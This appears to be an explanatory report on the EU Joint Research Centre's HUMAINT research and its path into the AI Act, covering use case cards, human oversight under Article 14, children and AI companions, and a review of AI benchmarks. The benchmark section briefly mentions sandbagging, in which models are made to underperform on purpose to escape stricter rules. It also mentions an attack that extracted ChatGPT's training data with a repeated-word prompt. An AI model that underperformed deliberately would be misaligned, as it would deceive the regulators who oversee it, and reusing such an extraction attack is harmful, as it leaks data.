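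The researchers also tested whether the recommendations changed attitudes. Six times during the study, participants rated how often they would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music, from 0 (not even once a month) to 5 (every day). They also took a test of unconscious associations, based on how fast people sort words. Willingness rose slightly after the four weeks of listening, but a month later the increase was no longer significant (p = 0.16). At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in willingness (p = 0.73) or in unconscious associations (p = 0.66). The abstract nevertheless highlights the role of diversity in making listeners more open to the genre, which these figures do not support. Participants had little room to become more open, as the median score was already 4 at the start.

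Varied recommendations changed what people believed about electronic music. At first, 79% of the varied group disagreed that it mostly uses acoustic instruments. By the end only about half disagreed, while the trance group barely changed. The varied group also came to see the genre as more diverse than the trance group did. Varied recommendations seem to have made people curious and taught them something about electronic music without making them like it more.

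### From Haru to today's chatbots

These experiments recorded moves, interactions, clicks and answers to questions about musical taste, but none measured wellbeing. Their results are also hard to apply to a chatbot that can talk about anything. The Tower of Hanoi always has a best move, which Haru could work out, but there is no formula for the best reply to a teenager who has quarrelled with a friend.

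The comparison is closer for schoolwork, though it can mislead. A chatbot normally waits for a question, like Haru in the condition that produced better results. But Haru gave only one move per request and left the rest to the child, whereas a chatbot can write the whole essay. If the children in the on-request group did better because they practised more, then what matters is how much work the help leaves them, and a chatbot that finishes the task is more like the turn-taking robot, or worse.

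The warning about children who treat machines as friends has become more relevant since 2022. Companies now sell AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (2026), from the European Parliament's Members' Research Service, reports a sharp rise in their use, particularly among the young. In some cases companions have drawn children into sexualised conversations or prompted them to harm themselves. These cases show that serious harm can happen, but not how often it does, or whether companions make other children feel less lonely.

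Surveys can at least show how common AI use is. EU Kids Online, a network of academic researchers, has the broadest recent data. Its latest comparative study (EU Kids Online, 2026) surveyed 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 European countries between April 2025 and April 2026, and included questions on generative AI. The network also published a separate report, Staksrud, Mascheroni and colleagues' *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI* (2026). In a London School of Economics (LSE) announcement of the same title, Mariya Stoilova, who co-wrote the report, describes children as curious and pragmatic about AI and says they are asking for guidance, skills and safeguards, not bans. The young people on the JRC's panel had wanted much the same five years earlier. Sonia Livingstone, who founded the network, warns in the same announcement that AI is changing children's lives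 unequally and could deepen existing inequalities.

HUMAINT did not write the report on generative AI, but Giovanna Mascheroni, who co-wrote it, had been an outside expert in the Joint Research Centre (JRC) workshops of 2021. The JRC has since started its own study, announced in *New research survey for young users of AI chatbots* (2026), a notice published in July on ECAT's website. The study looks at how adolescents and young people across the EU use and trust chatbots for emotional support and life advice, and how this might affect their relationships with their parents. The notice links the study to the JRC's research on human behaviour, which suggests a connection to HUMAINT.

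This research is much more directly about wellbeing than the puzzle and playlist studies were. A single survey will still have trouble separating cause from effect, because a teenager who confides in a chatbot and seldom talks to a parent may have stopped talking to the parent first. To find out which came first, the researchers would have to question the same young people repeatedly over months or years.

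## How did the research reach EU AI policy?

HUMAINT's researchers and their JRC colleagues have advised officials drafting the AI Act, built tools that help companies comply with it, and published findings that affect how authorities apply it. The tools are public and easy to trace, but the advice is much harder to trace because the text of a law does not show who suggested its wording.

### Advice during the negotiations

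The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The member states' governments agreed on their position in December 2022, the Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023, and the two sides reached a provisional agreement that December. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

HUMAINT's researchers were almost certainly advising on the text for part of that time. *Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2024) describes three Commission scientists, probably the paper's own JRC authors, whose daily work included scientific advice on the Act. This is good evidence that they gave advice, but it doesn't show what they recommended or whether the drafters accepted it.

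In *The landscape of facial processing applications*, Hupont, Tolan and colleagues (2022) sorted 60 uses of facial processing by the risk levels in the AI Act, which was then still a draft. Facial processing software uses pictures of faces to identify people or estimate their age or emotions, or it alters the pictures. Three of the four authors, including Gómez, worked at the JRC in Seville, and the fourth worked at the University of Cambridge.

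The Act regulates AI by use rather than by technique, so the researchers first had to find out what people used the software for. They took 12 technical tasks, such as face identification and lip reading, from the calls for papers of two leading conferences. A keyword search for these tasks found 37,194 papers from 2012 to 2021, but only 211 described and tested a specific application. The researchers also went through the websites of 183 companies. They kept a use if at least three papers described it or one company sold a related product.

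Of the 60 uses, 20 identified people, 7 sorted them into categories such as age or sex, 18 recognised emotions, and 15 did other things, such as counting people or making deepfakes. The researchers then gave each use one of the draft's four levels: prohibited, high risk, transparency risk (where people must be told about the AI) or minimal risk. They based these ratings on their own reading of the draft, which was still changing.

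Attendance software, which recognises the faces of students or workers, shows how a system's risk level could depend on its purpose. The researchers did not count it as remote identification, so by default its risk was minimal. But the same code could become high-risk if a school or employer used it to penalise people for absence, because the draft listed education and employment among the sensitive areas. Companies were already selling a lot of this software, probably helped by the pandemic.

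Parliament and the governments later changed some of the rules that the study had applied. Under the draft, most emotion recognition carried only a duty to inform people, and its use in education was at most high-risk. According to the European Commission's web page *AI Act*, the law now bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions and includes it among the high-risk uses elsewhere. Because the study applied the draft's categories, it is not evidence that the team argued for the ban.

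A change to the rules on data matches the study better. The draft required "error free" training data for high-risk systems. Hupont and colleagues pointed out that more than half the labels in the original version of one widely used face dataset were wrong. Even a newer dataset of 42 million images, cleaned automatically, had an error rate of just under 10%, or up to 4.2 million wrong labels. Article 10 of the final Act requires only that data be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The negotiators may have read the study, but they could have heard the same objection from any company that trains models.

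The team's earlier research on jobs was further from any particular law. The AI Act regulates how employers use AI on applicants and workers, not how many jobs it replaces. The framework that linked work tasks, cognitive abilities and AI benchmarks came out as a JRC technical report in 2020 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, with Tolan as first author and Gómez as last. Researchers still cite it, for example in *Follow the money* (2024), which measures how exposed occupations are to AI by looking at start-ups, and *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026). These citations show influence on other research rather than on policy.

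### A form for describing an AI system

A company has to state what its system is for before it can work out its duties under the Act. The team created a template for this called the use case card, which combines a table with a diagram in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard way of drawing how people interact with software. Hupont and Gómez first tried the idea on software that recognises emotions, in *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language* (2022). Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues (2023) released a first version of the general template while the Act was still under negotiation, and the team put the final version in HUMAINT's public code repository.

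One worked example is a phone app for people with visual impairments. The user wears goggles with a camera and presses a button to take a picture. The app then describes the scene aloud, including objects, written signs and people. If the user has registered a friend called John, the app can also say where John is sitting.

On the card's diagram, a box marks the limits of the system, ovals inside it stand for what the system does, and figures outside it stand for people. The figures include the user, the registered friends, and any strangers who happen to be in the picture. The table then records, among other things:

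| Field | Entry for the scene narrator |
|---|---|
| Type of product | Software |
| Safety component? | No, because it assists the user but has no safety function |
| Application areas | Social assistance; remote biometric identification |
| Open issues | Not for sighted users; the provider keeps no pictures and does no marketing with the information |

Social assistance was not a high-risk area, but remote biometric identification was, so recognising John makes the app high-risk. Hupont and colleagues note that a provider who wanted a lower-risk product would have to remove face recognition. The card shows this choice, which a vague description such as "an aid for blind people" would hide. Without face recognition, the provider has fewer duties and strangers have more privacy, but the app no longer tells the user who is in the room.

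The researchers designed the template in a two-day workshop with two policy experts and three scientists from the Commission and an outside UML specialist. The standard UML table lacked some fields that the Act made essential, so the participants added the type of product, the application area and whether the system was a safety component. They also proposed a public collection of completed cards, which might help small companies with few lawyers. One participant said the cards "would give companies a hook to go through the AI Act".

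Eleven scientists who worked on EU digital policy then answered a questionnaire about how clear, detailed and useful the cards were. This is a weak test of a tool meant largely for companies, because the respondents already knew the Act reasonably well and the questionnaire asked for their opinions. A better test would give companies the same systems to classify, with and without a card, and count the mistakes.

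The Act does not require anyone to use the cards. *AI Cards* (2024), a later framework, also covers risk management and adds a machine-readable version. Its conclusion presents the framework as possible input to Commission guidelines and European standards, but does not show that it has yet influenced either.

### Human oversight

Article 14 is the part of the Act closest to HUMAINT's research on decisions. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, keep automation bias in mind, interpret the system's output, override it, and stop the system.

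Corrêa et al. argue that Article 14 leaves out a good deal about human oversight. They criticise how the Act divides oversight duties between the companies that supply systems and those that use them, and its lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last. The word "fairness" appears only five times in the Act, and the binding part never defines it.

The JRC's report on the hiring and lending experiment is directly relevant to these gaps, but it came too late to change Article 14. The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained the article, including the warning about automation bias. The researchers first presented their results in 2024, after the provisional agreement, and the EU Policy Lab announced the full report on 10 January 2025. The Lab therefore presented it as help for "future standards and guidelines".

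HUMAINT's Catalan research called for human oversight in 2020, early enough to have influenced the EU's requirement for it. But the Commission's expert group had already included human oversight in its 2019 guidelines, so the research could have supported the requirement without being its origin.

The delay to the Act's high-risk duties has given the 2025 report more time to be useful. These duties, which cover recruitment, credit scoring and the other high-risk uses listed in the Act, were due to apply in August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

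| Date | AI Act | Research |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal, including Article 14 | – |
| June 2022 | Negotiations under way | Facial processing study |
| June 2023 | Parliament's amendments | First version of use case cards |
| December 2023 | Provisional agreement | – |
| August 2024 | Entry into force | – |
| January 2025 | – | Full report on the oversight experiment |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for listed high-risk uses | – |

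The clearest official use of the report so far is in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, guidance that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published in September 2025. The EDPS cites the experiment in advising organisations to treat oversight as a real safeguard. It repeats the finding that professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the other, and adds that employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

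The point about company interests came from the interviews and workshops, according to the EU Policy Lab. It has weaker support than the result about the two models, because the experiment paid professionals for good choices but gave them no employer whose interests they might consider. The EDPS still relies on the point to argue that an organisation's culture can make oversight ineffective.

Several other cases in the guidance concern people who trusted a system too much. In one study of 27 radiologists, for example, accuracy fell sharply when an AI tool suggested the wrong reading of a mammogram. In the JRC's experiment, by contrast, the models influenced the professionals, but the professionals gave fair advice no more weight than biased advice. A rule written only to prevent excessive trust would not correct that problem. The EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation, so the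 paper does not settle what Article 14 requires.

European standards, which carry a presumption of compliance, could do more to settle that. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only a standard on quality management had appeared. No finished European standard on human oversight therefore existed that could include the JRC's findings. The Commission's guidelines on banned practices and on the definition of an AI system deal with other questions.

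Outsiders may struggle to see which research the standards bodies use. In November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Rules that protect children

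The JRC's 2022 report on children's rights appeared during the negotiations, so it could have reached lawmakers in time. However, the Commission's proposal would already have banned some systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities and required companies to consider whether a high-risk system was likely to affect children. The JRC's youth panel first met in the month the proposal came out.

The Act does not adopt the report's most distinctive idea, "AI minimisation", which would have been easy to recognise in a law. Under the Act, a company can sell a minimal-risk system to children without showing that the system serves a valuable purpose.

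Later rules address some of the same problems as the report. In December 2026, a ban took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act cover recommender systems and age checks, which the JRC had discussed in 2022. These concerns were common by then, so the overlap is weak evidence that officials drew on the report.

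### General-purpose models and online platforms

The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include the large language models behind chatbots. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and officials may use benchmark results to decide which models qualify. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) examined whether benchmarks are good enough for such decisions.

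They reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticised benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and grouped the problems under nine headings. Some problems are technical. For example, a model may have seen the test questions during training, or the test may not measure the ability it is named after. Developers can also make a model do worse on purpose (sandbagging), which matters if a high score brings stricter rules. Other problems come from the way researchers and companies work. For example, a benchmark can become standard because many people cite it, even if nobody has checked its quality.

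Benchmarks also become outdated quickly, because they no longer distinguish between models once most score close to 100%. This has happened to many benchmarks that were hard in 2025. A model that passes every safety test may still have weaknesses that nobody thought to test for. In 2023, for example, researchers got ChatGPT to release several megabytes of its training data by asking it to repeat the word "poem" forever.

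Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks alone cannot provide the assurance policymakers want, and that regulators need a standard way to judge which benchmarks to trust. They started from well-known critical papers, followed the citations, and kept only work whose main subject was a fault in benchmarking. This is a good way to collect possible faults, but it does not show how common they are, because it would leave out a paper showing that a benchmark worked well.

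The review was better timed than the oversight report. It appeared in February 2025, six months before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. Outside experts were still drafting the Code of Practice, a document that companies can follow to show compliance, and its first two drafts had named benchmarks as an example of the best evaluations. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had still not asked for formal standards for these models by October 2026, which makes the Code more important.

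The review's seven authors all worked at the JRC, four in Seville, two in Brussels and one in Ispra, Italy. Other sources clearly identify only Gómez as a member of HUMAINT. David Fernández-Llorca probably belonged to it too, since he co-wrote *Use case cards*. The review gives each author's location but not their team, so it is safer to call it JRC research with HUMAINT's participation. Gómez and Fernández-Llorca have since worked more closely with the officials who apply these rules, writing the 2026 article on proportionate risk evaluations with AI Office staff.

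Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to matter for the Digital Services Act as well, because the largest platforms must have their algorithms audited regularly. HUMAINT's position alongside ECAT's investigators makes it easier for it to contribute to this work. Its current research on recommender systems and young people's use of chatbots could help the Commission decide what risks to look for on a platform, though that falls short of providing evidence in a case against a company.

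### Working for the enforcer

The Commission proposed the AI Act, enforces its rules on general-purpose models and supervises the largest platforms. It also employs scientists who study whether such rules work. The Joint Research Centre lists contributions to EU AI policy among HUMAINT's priorities, so its researchers are expected to work closely with officials.

The policy experts at the use case workshop knew which details decided a system's risk level, which an academic team might have taken months to work out. But the people who designed and assessed the template all worked for the Commission, contributed to EU policy or had been invited by those who did. They were well placed to make the Act's categories easier to use, but less likely to question the categories themselves.

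HUMAINT nevertheless published several results that were awkward for the Commission. The facial processing study showed that the Commission's demand for error-free data was far from achievable. The oversight experiment cast doubt on one of the Act's main safeguards, and the benchmark review questioned a method that the Act relies on.

The papers on facial processing, use case cards and benchmarks also had the usual protections of academic work, to varying degrees. The first two had co-authors from outside the Commission and appeared in journals, and anyone can check the use case templates. The articles on use case cards and benchmarks carry the standard disclaimer about the authors' views. This leaves researchers freer to criticise, but it also lets the Commission ignore them without explaining why.

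These protections apply to publications, but much of the team's influence may come from private advice. An outsider can read what the researchers wrote about error-free data in 2022, but cannot tell whether they told the drafters the same thing, or said it earlier or more bluntly. If the JRC published its advice on a law and the drafters' replies after negotiations ended, readers could compare that advice with the team's publications.
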